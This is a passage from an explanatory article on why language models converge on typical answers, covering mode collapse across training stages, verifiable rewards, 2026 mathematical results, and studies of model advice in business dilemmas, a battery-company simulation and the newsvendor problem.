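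A more important simplification is that the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token. The two are the same for a one-token answer such as "walk". But if raters respond to the average, an answer of n tokens has γ = 1 + α/(nβ), which is only 1.03 for 100 tokens. The example therefore suits short verdicts and gives little indication of how far training would shift a two-page memo towards the usual advice.

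Zhang and colleagues had in mind cases such as a request for a joke, where many replies are equally good and typicality breaks the tie. In the car-wash question, "drive" is so much better than "walk" that it should win easily if the rater notices the car. A rater who misses the car will see the two answers as equally good and prefer the familiar one. Even in HelpSteer, a "correct" answer is one that a rater judged correct. On this account, the bias should do the most harm where raters find quality hard to judge, which is common in judgement tasks.

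### Where the narrowing sets in

If raters' taste were the main cause of mode collapse, most of the narrowing should happen during preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this on Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every training stage. They collected 16 answers to each question on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

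| Olmo 3 version | Fine-tuning on example answers | Preference training | Verifiable rewards | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | only stage | 93% |

In both Think and Instruct, the largest loss came before any comparison of answers. Karouzos and colleagues trace it to the training data. Think was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, while Instruct's examples came from more varied sources. Those two models had been through post-training themselves, so they may have passed on a bias that began with human raters, a possibility the experiment can't rule out.

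Instruct lost 23 points in preference training, which looks more like what Zhang and colleagues describe, but some of the preferences it was trained on came from a GPT model instead of people. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety partly because it changed less. Its versions solved 49–61% of a set of school maths problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

Losing some of this variety did no harm, because a model's answers also become more alike when it stops giving wrong ones. When Karouzos and colleagues looked at correct answers alone, only 38% of the drop in variety remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, Think and Instruct beat the base model in over 97% of comparisons, while their stories became much more similar to each other.

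Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a steadier decline in the previous generation, OLMo-2. They asked models to choose at random between options with stated odds and measured the distance between those odds and the actual choices, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after fine-tuning on examples, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after training on verifiable rewards. It also grew in a Mistral model trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback. So raters' preferences can't be the whole explanation, although every stage may contribute.

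Jang and colleagues also found that the narrowing can hide knowledge without destroying it. They wanted GPT-4o to reproduce the results of American opinion surveys. When it answered once in the role of each of 100 imaginary people, it was 0.46 away from the real results on their measure. When it estimated the spread of opinion directly, in a single reply, the distance was 0.22. (Zhang and colleagues use the same idea as a prompting technique.)

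Models can also give more varied answers than people do. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared four small models with people by measuring how often two answers to the same question matched. On survey questions, three of the models' answers matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. On programming problems, the models' solutions were 0.74 to 1.64 times as similar to each other as people's were, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought both the less varied and the more varied models closer to the human level.

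Typicality bias is therefore best seen as one of several causes of mode collapse. Diversity is also only indirect evidence of soundness. A model can give the same sound answer every time, or give sixteen different answers that all miss the hidden constraint. Mode collapse is dangerous when the repeated answer does not account for the details of the case.

### Rewards for checked results

Verifiable rewards remove the influence of raters' taste from training, but they can still narrow the range of a model's answers. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a set of tasks that each have many correct solutions, such as colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. A program checks each solution and identifies which one it is. They trained a small Qwen model on five kinds of task with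 three training methods, and the variety of its correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 combinations.

D'Aliberti and colleagues propose that a feedback loop is the cause. Every correct solution earns the same reward, but the model can only learn from the solutions it produces. If it slightly favours one at the start, training reinforces that one more often, which makes it even more frequent. The rarer solutions eventually stop appearing, so training can no longer reinforce them. To break the loop, they stored one example of every solution the model found and trained it on all of them equally. This raised both accuracy and variety.

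The leading models give an even narrower range of answers. On the harder colouring problems, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, but eight attempts at the same problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average.

Researchers disagree about why training narrows a model's answers. d'Aliberti and colleagues hold that a right-or-wrong reward favours no correct solution over another, and that the learning process causes the narrowing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the objective of maximising average reward, and treats the penalty for moving away from the base model as only restraining the effect. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the problem arises when that penalty is small, because a model that can't reproduce the ideal spread of correct answers then gains more from being correct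 than from staying varied. These three explanations concern the algorithm, while Zhang and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the data. The two kinds of explanation are compatible, since biased ratings would narrow the answers even if the algorithm were perfect.

The difference matters most for soundness when the familiar answer is wrong. Suppose the base model gives a familiar wrong answer 98% of the time and an unusual right one 2% of the time. A program awards 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, so there is no α. With β = 0.19 as before, the solution for π* multiplies the right answer's weight by exp(1/0.19), or about 193. That gives 0.02 × 193 = 3.86 against 0.98 for the wrong answer, so the right answer's share rises from 2% to 80%. If the reward came instead from human raters who couldn't tell which answer was right and had the typicality bias of the earlier example,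 the right answer's share would fall to about one in six million.

When a program checks answers and rewards the right ones, training can make a rare right answer common, but only if the model sometimes produces it. A model that gives the right answer 2% of the time has about a 28% chance of giving it at least once in 16 attempts, and over many rounds of training it will. An answer with a base probability of one in a billion would almost certainly never be rewarded, though training on easier problems first might make it more likely.

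### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a hard test for a system that can only give the conventional answer, because the conventional approaches have already failed on them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers that one of its models had written on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, which a patient search might find.

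One of the papers concerns whether an algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, if it has a solution in fractions. This is a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which mathematicians settled for whole-number solutions in 1970. The version for fractions stayed open because nobody could find a suitable formula to pick out the whole numbers from the fractions. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's proof gets around this by not defining the whole numbers at all.

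Another result contradicted a long-standing conjecture, that the exponent of matrix multiplication equals 2. The exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two large square tables of numbers grows with their size. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the proof OpenAI released in November that it is 9/4. A model that repeated what experts usually wrote would have answered 2. The faster method behind the result had come out in October, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, has since worked it out as an explicit algorithm. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with the help of internal Claude models, proved the most famous conjecture of all, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns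 the distribution of the prime numbers.

In *The Mathocalypse*, a blog post on the October release, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) credits all 372 proofs with "clever new ideas". Leech and colleagues are less sure about the originality of one of the biggest, a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. The paper presenting that result describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But even a new combination of known methods is not the typical answer, especially when specialists had worked on the problem for decades without finding it.

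The results alone don't show that verifiable rewards were responsible. These models are also larger and reason for longer than their predecessors, and they can draw on an enormous mathematical literature. Still, mathematics is one of the main subjects in which developers can reward correct results automatically, so we would expect training to overcome the tendency to reproduce familiar text there first.

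Checking also helps after training. OpenAI's model was given about 4,000 problems, and more than nine in ten produced nothing for the release. Those failures hardly matter when a failed proof can be discarded. At the time of the release, 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The directors deciding on a new market have no comparable way to pick out one good memo from nine bad ones.

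### Is the limit inherent?

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thinks the difference between models and people goes deeper than training. *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (Scientific American, 2026) puts the argument this way: "Where a human judges, a model correlates." On this view, a model has contact only with text, so it can't form a belief, check one against the world or represent truth at all.

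Quattrociocchi and colleagues asked 50 people and six models to rate the credibility of news sources and explain their ratings. The ratings were often similar, but people cited facts, past events and experience, while the models' explanations reflected patterns of language, such as which words tend to occur together. When given moral dilemmas, the models used the language of duty and harm and produced "what if" reasoning. Quattrociocchi thinks they were reproducing how people write about such choices, without deliberating.

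These experiments show that models and people explain themselves differently. They are weaker evidence about how either reaches a judgement, since an explanation given afterwards may not describe the process that led to the answer. They fall well short of showing that models can't represent truth. The mathematical results make the broad version of the argument hard to maintain, because there were no existing proofs for a model to reproduce, and on matrix multiplication the literature pointed to the wrong answer.

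A narrower version of the argument still holds. A model could become excellent at proofs without getting any better at judging whether a treatment will help a patient or a product will sell abroad. A proof is itself a text, and its correctness depends on nothing outside mathematics, whereas these outcomes depend on facts that may appear in no text.

The rival view is that models have the tendencies their training rewarded, so different rewards would produce different tendencies. McCoy and colleagues interpret the results for o1 as showing that training to reason improved the model, and that its remaining sensitivity to how probable a text is probably comes from next-word prediction. Several studies of mode collapse are also consistent with this view. Skobelev and colleagues changed the variety of models' answers by changing the data, and d'Aliberti and colleagues did so by changing the training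 method. Neither would have been possible if the architecture forced models to give the typical answer. But these researchers tested models on ciphers, survey responses and puzzles, and didn't test whether a change in training leads to sounder advice.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between how well models perform on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced. This was one early test in a single field, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it as models improve. Models may also still be improving at open-ended work, but more slowly than on easily verified tasks.

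Both views predict such a gap, so its existence doesn't show which is right. They differ on what would happen if developers found a good reward for open-ended work. If the training signal is the problem, models should start to give sounder answers, including unusual ones when the case needs them. If Quattrociocchi is right, models should only get better at sounding as if they had judged well.

The evidence so far favours the training signal as the explanation, mainly because models have already departed from conventional approaches in the field where the signal is best. The gap may still not close soon, because a reward for good strategic advice has to be based either on people's opinions of the advice, which reintroduces typicality bias, or on its results, which come late and depend a good deal on luck.

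## Do models fit their advice to the case?

A single strategy memo doesn't show whether the model would have advised another company differently, so researchers have to ask about many companies and compare the advice. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) did this for seven common business dilemmas and found that the advice hardly changed. They called this *trendslop*, a tendency to choose fashionable management ideas over reasoning about the particular firm.

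### Seven business dilemmas

Romasanta and colleagues tested seven leading models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok. In each trial, a model had to choose between two options for a company. Rogelberg (2026) reports 15,000 simulations in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. The table shows which options the models tended to choose.

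| Dilemma | Option the models favoured |
|---|---|
| Differentiation (a distinctive product) or commodification (a standard product at a low price) | Differentiation |
| Augmentation (technology that helps workers) or automation | Augmentation |
| Long term or short term | Long term |
| Collaboration or competition | Collaboration |
| Decentralisation or centralisation | Decentralisation |
| Incremental or radical change | Incremental change |
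| Exploration (new activities) or exploitation (existing strengths) | Varied by model; ChatGPT tended towards exploration |

The preferences for differentiation and augmentation were nearly universal, according to *AI Strategy Consulting*, the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary of the study. In her own summary, Levina compares the models to a junior consultant "parroting what’s popular rather than what’s right for a particular situation".

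The researchers also varied the company, from a start-up to a conglomerate, and the form of the question, from an open one to a request for pros and cons. Neither changed the advice much. IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* adds that the core advice stayed the same even when the prompt in effect rewarded variety. Describing the company in detail had a modest effect, which the newsletter AI Marketing Insights puts at about 11%. If that means percentage points, a model that had recommended differentiation to 95 firms in 100 would still recommend it to 84.

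The names of the options may explain part of the result. Romasanta and colleagues trace the pattern to training text, where "differentiation" and "augmentation" have pleasant associations and "commodification" has unpleasant ones. Raters who favor familiar text could reinforce it. But few managers would describe their own plan as commodification. A model that advises against "commodification" might recommend the same plan if it were called "cost leadership", the established term for competing through low costs. Testing this requires giving the options neutral names, not just rewording the rest of the question.

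A model could also favour an option because of its place in the prompt. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) studied models that chose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards, and found that small, incidental differences led to stable preferences.

Models also do not always push managers towards the agreeable option. MIT Sloan Management Review's *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making* reports a 2024 experiment in which managers worked on a problem about employee behaviour and working conditions. Those who used ChatGPT were more likely to propose controls than people-centred measures, which is hard to explain as a bias towards progressive buzzwords. McBride (2026) has a broader explanation and calls language models "mean articulation machines" because they are sensitive to how often things appear in their training data. On that account, a model may suggest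 a new rule for a staffing problem because that is the usual answer, even if the usual answer to a strategy question is more inspiring.

### A firm that should compete on price

A hypothetical company sells road salt to town councils. Each council publishes a specification, collects sealed bids and must buy from the lowest bidder that meets the specification. The company sells 200,000 tonnes a year at 50 a tonne, and each tonne costs it 46, so it makes a profit of 800,000 a year. It has 1.2 million to invest.

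A model with the preferences in the table would probably suggest a premium salt, perhaps one that does less damage to cars and bridges. Suppose this salt adds 3 to the cost of each tonne. If the company keeps its price at 50, its profit falls to 200,000. If it charges 53, it loses the bids, since the councils can't pay extra for a benefit that isn't in the specification.

The unfashionable option is a new unloading dock, which would cost the whole 1.2 million and save 3 a tonne. If price and volume stay the same, annual profit would rise to 1.4 million and the dock would pay for itself in two years.

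The dock looks better on those figures, but a sound recommendation would have to take more into account. If competitors can build the same dock, bids will fall and the councils will get most of the saving. Sales depend on the weather, so two mild winters could leave the company short of cash just after it has spent its reserves. A customer outside the bidding system, such as the operator of a toll bridge, might also gladly pay for less corrosion.

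The councils' rules matter most. If the councils began to score bids partly on corrosion, the premium salt could become the better investment, even with no change at the company.

### When is a uniform answer wrong?

Romasanta and colleagues reasoned that advice based on the details of each situation would vary, and Rogelberg reports that they took the lack of variety as evidence of bias. Checking for variety is a weaker test than checking against an answer key. If 95 of every 100 companies in the trials should have differentiated, a model that always said so would be right 95% of the time, and a model with more varied answers could easily do worse. If half of them should have competed on price, the first model would give the same answers and be wrong half the time.

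Even a good adviser has little reason to change their advice when they know few details of the case. Suppose a consultant believes that differentiation suits four firms in five, and then learns only that the client is a conglomerate. If conglomerates are twice as common among firms that should compete on price as among firms that should differentiate, the odds in favour of differentiation fall from 4:1 to 2:1, or from 80% to 67%, and the consultant still recommends it. A forced choice does not show that change in confidence, as in the car-wash experiment.

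The weak effect of detailed descriptions is better evidence for the researchers' view, since a full account of a business should often include a decisive detail. But how much the advice should have shifted depends on how many of the descriptions included one. Matched pairs, which Li and colleagues used for everyday choices, would give a clearer answer. A researcher could describe the salt company twice, once with the lowest-bid rule and once with corrosion scoring, and count how often the recommendation changes.

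Models respond to some facts about a company. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) found that describing a firm's culture substantially changed models' answers to questions about sustainability. It is unclear whether this improved the answers, because they implied that a market-oriented culture matters for environmental performance, and earlier research on real organisations had found no such relation.

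Models can also give different advice on the same case. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* describes a test in which 600 volunteers ran 12 fixed prompts asking for brands or products nearly 3,000 times on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI. Two replies to the same prompt almost never contained the same list. The differences were mostly random, though someone who saw only the lists might think the models were tailoring their advice.

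Some studies use the judgement of human experts as a yardstick. *Generative AI Evaluation Strategic Decisions* compared how language models and experts ranked two sets of 60 business models. The language models' individual evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but their combined rankings tended to resemble the experts'. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) used a start-up accelerator and a competition, and found that language models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. Experts follow fashions too, so agreement with them doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. But a language model whose evaluations did not depend on the differences between businesses would be unlikely to rank them as experts do.

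Saying what a particular company should do differently may be the harder part. According to *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), recent benchmarks, including one by Allen and McDonald, show that leading models write coherent strategies but struggle to adapt, to respond to competitors and to find a distinctive position. The last weakness matters because the models' most common recommendation is to differentiate, which is of little use to a company unless the adviser can say how.

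### Recommending both options

When the prompt allowed it, the models often recommended both options instead of choosing one, for instance differentiation together with low costs. *Strategy Trendslop*, an article from the strategy-software vendor StratNavApp, contrasts this with the management scholar Michael Porter's warning about firms that get "stuck in the middle". Such a firm spends too much to match the cheapest competitor and too little to match the best product, so it loses customers to both.

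The salt company's case shows how a combined recommendation can be empty. A memo might advise the company to "reduce costs while developing a premium range", but the dock would use up the whole budget and would be useless if only half built. The directors would still have to decide where to put the 1.2 million. The advice is also hard to prove wrong, because anyone defending it could cite the part about costs if the premium salt failed, or the part about a premium range if a competitor succeeded with one.

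*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* reports a randomised trial with 305 MBA students, in which help from a language model increased the number of alternatives they generated. A longer list can include a good idea that everyone had missed, but the directors still have to decide what to give up.

Sometimes a company should pursue both options. With 2 million to spend, the salt company could build the dock and try the premium salt on the toll bridge. Recommending both is a real choice if the recommendation specifies how much money each project gets, which one stops if cash runs short and what result would change the plan. In a forced choice between two options, this answer would count as a failure to follow instructions, even though it might be the best advice.

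### Similar replies within and between models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much replies to the same question differed, whereas Romasanta and colleagues changed the company and looked for a change in the advice. Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended queries that people had put to a chatbot, most of them for creative writing and about 15% for brainstorming and ideas. They tested more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail.

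The similarity tests used 100 of these queries. Each model answered each query 50 times, with settings that allowed plenty of randomness. Another program converted every reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers then calculated how similar the embeddings were, with a score of 1 meaning that two embeddings point in the same direction. Replies from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

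Some replies shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a collection of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, though models from the same developer are more likely to match. Jiang and colleagues call this convergence an "Artificial Hivemind".

In their best-known example, the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. On a plot, the 1,250 replies formed two main groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

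In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor test with 15 mostly newer models and obtained 750 replies. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. They also had a model label 2,150 replies that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 open models. The river accounted for 90.2% of those and weaving for only 3.3%. So there was one dominant image and many rare ones, rather than two main ideas.

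Time also drew some of the least varied replies of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. On average, the most common idea on each topic accounted for 48% of the replies that the labelling model could classify. That is still a lot of repetition, but far less than the river example suggests.

Their more serious objection is that a similarity of 0.8 is less unusual than it looks. It is far above the median of about 0.11 for replies to unrelated questions, but two replies to the same question share a topic, a vocabulary and a rough length even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. In one of the original tests, with a setting meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so the excess similarity is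 real, but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated questions implies.

Neither paper shows that people would give more varied answers. The river is an ancient image for time, and people asked for a metaphor might often choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that models had written most of them.

The later test suggests that newer models still give similar replies. Across its 15 models, the average similarity between replies from the same model was 0.805, in line with the original result. The group included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its OpenAI models were all versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The test therefore gives a reasonable picture of early 2026, but it is not direct evidence about the strongest models at the end of the year.

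Repetition alone doesn't make advice unsound, but similar replies can cause a different kind of trouble when the people asking are competitors.

### When competitors get the same advice

The IBTimes UK article warns that companies may find it harder to stand out if they all receive similar guidance. Advice that is sound for one firm can become unsound when its rivals follow it too.

Five firms are about to enter a market with a premium segment worth 10 million a year in profit and a budget segment worth 6 million. Each firm can enter only one, and the firms in a segment share its profit equally.

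| Firms in the premium segment | Profit for each premium firm | Profit for each budget firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 million | 1.5 million |
| 2 | 5.0 million | 2.0 million |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 3.0 million |
| 4 | 2.5 million | 6.0 million |
| 5 | 2.0 million | no firms |

The premium segment is the better choice for a firm that considers only the market. But if all five firms choose it, each earns 2 million, while a firm that switched to the budget segment would earn 6 million. The only split in which no firm gains by switching is three in the premium segment and two in the budget segment.

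Suppose five firms each follow their adviser, and each adviser independently recommends the premium segment half the time. The chance that all five choose it is about 3%. If the firms use models that recommend it 80% of the time, the chance is about 33%. The right answer for each firm depends on what the others have been told, but none of their prompts includes that information. A good adviser could allow for this by asking how many competitors are likely to reach the same conclusion.

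Firms that follow the same advice also share its mistakes. If separate advisers misjudge demand in different directions, some firms build too much capacity and others too little, but if all the firms rely on one overestimate, the whole industry overbuilds. If two models tend to make the same errors, consulting the second offers less protection than a second opinion normally would.

Some convergence is harmless. Advice to keep a cash reserve or test the backups is good for every firm, because one company's backups don't make another's less useful. Convergence is most dangerous when the value of a choice depends on others not making it, as when firms pursue the same market position or try to buy the same investment.

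These studies measured models' replies, not what companies did afterwards. Firms have different skills and private information, and managers may ignore the advice or carry it out in different ways. The effect also depends on what the model replaces. Consultants and business schools also spread fashions, so a company that would otherwise have hired Levina's junior consultant may lose little variety. An industry has more variety to lose if its managers previously relied on their own, differing knowledge of the trade.

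## How well do model decisions turn out when results can be measured?

Nobody can say for certain how a company would have done with different advice, but in a simulation every player starts from the same position, so researchers can compare the results. Allen and McDonald had 34 models run a fictional battery manufacturer in Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach strategy and innovation.

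### A battery company over eight years

The player manages two energy storage technologies. An established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and supercapacitors, which are newer, bring in the rest. Each year the player sets 14 numbers: a sales forecast and a price for each technology, and the shares of a small research budget that go to five kinds of improvement for each.

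Around the fourth year, foreign competitors push prices down in the old business. Supercapacitors need several years of steady funding before many customers want them, but after that sales can grow very quickly. Players usually do best by protecting the old business's profits while making modest early investments in the new one. A player who invests too much too soon runs out of money. In the standard version, players also lose their jobs if they make a loss three years in a row or sell far less than forecast.

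Allen and McDonald asked six models about Back Bay Battery, a well-known game, and four could explain how to win it. The pair therefore renamed the company, the technologies and the customers, and rewrote the briefing. None of the six models gave useful advice about the renamed game.

The human average used for comparison comes from the first attempts of 249 MBA students from 2018 to 2025. It is only a rough reference point because the students were taking a course that covered this dilemma, which probably helped them. They also played outside class, and some of the later ones may have used ChatGPT despite instructions not to.

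The game doesn't declare a winner, so Allen and McDonald built a composite score from three results:

- total profit over the eight years;
- total revenue, leaving out supercapacitor sales in the final year;
- supercapacitor sales in the final year, as a sign of how well placed the company is for the future.

They rescaled each result x to (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest), so that the worst run scored 0 and the best scored 1, then averaged the three scores.

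GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored well below the students. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the students' average. But GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, which did better on most other tests, scored below that average.

These stronger models tended to spend their research money on the old business. GPT-5 typically proposed stopping all supercapacitor research because it would take too long to pay off. The result was high profit, but low revenue and very little from the new technology. Yet GPT-5 had been among the models that generally preferred the long term to the short term when researchers posed the choice in the abstract.

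### Is high profit a failure?

Whether these models did badly depends on how much the new technology should count. Take two invented runs:

| | Profit | Revenue | New technology | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious run | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| Balanced run | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 |

The balanced run scores higher with equal weights. If profit has weight w and the other two results share the remainder equally, the cautious run scores 0.2 + 0.7w and the balanced run 0.5 + 0.1w, so the cautious run scores higher when w is more than one half. In the models' runs, revenue and final supercapacitor sales tended to rise and fall together (correlation 0.76), so the composite score comes close to counting growth twice and profit once.

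The prompt asked the models to make strategic decisions for the coming year but didn't give them a goal. GPT-5's decisions might have suited an owner who planned to retire in eight years. To test whether the models had treated profit as the goal, Allen and McDonald told them to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly and still did worse than the lighter models had without the instruction, so a different reading of the goal doesn't explain the whole gap. o3-mini did much worse with the instruction because it overspent on supercapacitors and was fired before the game ended.

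The rule about firing also affected the results. When Allen and McDonald removed it, GPT-5 and o3 still earned little from supercapacitors, but the newer GPT-5.2 took first place and o3-mini dropped noticeably. Under the rule, o3-mini had done well partly by setting cautious prices that kept it from being fired, and in many runs it had invested very little in the new technology.

Release date does not fully explain the results either. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day, but one did better than the students' average and the other did worse, so size or training may matter more than age.

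There is good evidence that several of the strongest models of 2025 neglected an uncertain investment that would have paid off. The evidence for a general decline in strategic ability is much weaker, and the paper has no results for models released in 2026. The game's designers also decided in advance that supercapacitors would succeed if the player funded them properly. Many real technologies never succeed, so a manager who declines such a bet may be making a sound decision even if it would have won.

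### Can prediction supply a theory?

Felin and Holweg argued in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that AI is poorly suited to this kind of investment. They call AI "largely backward-looking and imitative" in a passage that Allen and McDonald quote. In their view, AI works out what is probable from past data, whereas people can look forward and come up with something new. A strategist needs a theory of cause and effect that explains how an idea with no record of success could work.

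After three years in the battery game, the supercapacitor's record is mostly costs. Anyone who projects that record forward will cancel the research. But a manager might reason that warehouse operators will switch as soon as a supercapacitor stores enough energy, and that two more years of research will get it there. From this theory, the manager can work out which improvement to fund and what would prove the theory wrong, such as a unit that stores enough energy and still doesn't sell.

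GPT-5 decided to stop the research because of long delays and poor fit with current demand, as Felin and Holweg would expect. But o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded, which counts against Felin and Holweg's view because those models also learned from past text. Allen and McDonald conclude that models may be better at forward-looking decisions than critics had assumed.

However, the danger of ignoring a new technology is one of the best-known lessons in business writing, and a model can recognise it whatever the company is called. A model that invests in supercapacitors may be giving the familiar answer, which happens to be right in this game. The students had just studied the same lesson. A better test of Felin and Holweg's argument would be a version of the game in which the new technology never becomes good enough and the yearly data show signs of this, because a player who only knew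 the lesson would keep investing.

Researchers have also tested how well models use a causal theory they are given. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 students on problems in which two independent causes can produce the same effect. For example, a shop's sales might fall because of roadworks or a new competitor. If the manager learns that there are roadworks, a new competitor becomes less likely, because the roadworks already explain the fall. People usually lower their estimate of the second cause too little in such cases. Most of the models lowered it more, which brought them closer to what probability theory requires.

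Dettki and colleagues then fitted a simple formula to the answers. If both causes are equally strong, it is

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)^k

where k is the number of causes present, m is the strength of each cause and b is the chance that something nobody mentioned produces the effect. With m = 0.9 and b = 0, one cause makes the effect 90% likely, and without either cause the effect never happens. With m = 0.7 and b = 0.2, the figures are 76% and 20%. Most models were closer to the first pattern and people to the second.

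Neither pattern is wrong, because the problems gave no probabilities, but the first is risky in business. An adviser who reasoned that way would rule out a fall in sales as long as there were no roadworks and no competitor, although a real shop can lose customers for many reasons the prompt doesn't mention. These results suggest that models can apply a causal theory consistently, sometimes more consistently than people, but allow too little for causes the theory leaves out.

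### How many to order

The newsvendor problem is a much simpler business decision, and it has an exact answer. A seller must decide how many units to buy before knowing the demand, and unsold units are worthless. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model on this problem. The product sold for 12 francs, and demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. Each model placed 15 orders and learned the actual demand after each one.

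If a unit costs 3, an extra unit earns 9 when it sells and loses 3 when it doesn't. It is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is above 25%. The best order is therefore 225, since demand exceeds that number a quarter of the time. If a unit costs 9, the possible gain is 3 and the possible loss is 9, so the seller needs a 75% chance of a sale and should order only 75. In general, with price p and cost c, the best order q satisfies

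P(demand ≤ q) = (p − c) / p

The table shows the average orders when the prompt didn't include this formula, and the profit each would earn on average. The human figures come from an experiment published in 2000.

| | Order at cost 3 | Expected profit | Order at cost 9 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 225 | 1,017 | 75 | 114 |
| People | 177 | 970 | 134 | 46 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 979 | 175 | −84 |
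| GPT-4o | 176 | 968 | 169 | −61 |
| Llama 8B | 148 | 897 | 158 | −22 |

People and all three models ordered too little of the cheap product and too much of the expensive one. This made little difference to profit at a cost of 3, but at a cost of 9, any order above 151 loses money on average. All three models ordered more than that, while people still made a small profit.

An order near the average demand of 150 seems prudent regardless of unit costs, and the models' explanations, in which "balance" was one of the most common words, made it seem more prudent. After a round of high demand, GPT-4o ordered 230 units when the best order was 75, and explained that it was balancing profit against the risk of leftover stock.

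Models also reacted strongly to the previous round, although demand in one round does not predict demand in the next. After the largest errors, GPT-4o moved its order towards the last demand figure 83–100% of the time, depending on which cost came first. People did so 17–38% of the time and usually left their order unchanged. *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a university summary from NTU, describes a similar pattern in another experiment, where models gave more consistent answers than people to identical scenarios but reacted more sharply to small changes.

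In a version where the prompt included the formula and demand was between 901 and 1,200, GPT-4o's average orders were within about 0.1% of the best, while GPT-4 missed by up to 1.3% and the Llama model by up to 11%. Liu and colleagues attribute the errors to the models' architecture because they persisted even with the formula, but GPT-4o's did not persist. One GPT-4 reply gave 225 as the formula's result, then cut the order to 210 to limit the surplus. Liu and colleagues list this reply under the condition where the correct figure was 75, so either the label is wrong or GPT-4 had also misapplied the formula.

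The paper also proposes a "paradox of intelligence", in which a more sophisticated model makes less rational decisions. The claim rests mainly on GPT-4 doing worse than GPT-4o. Since GPT-4o is the newer model, the experiment is weak evidence that greater ability makes decisions less rational.

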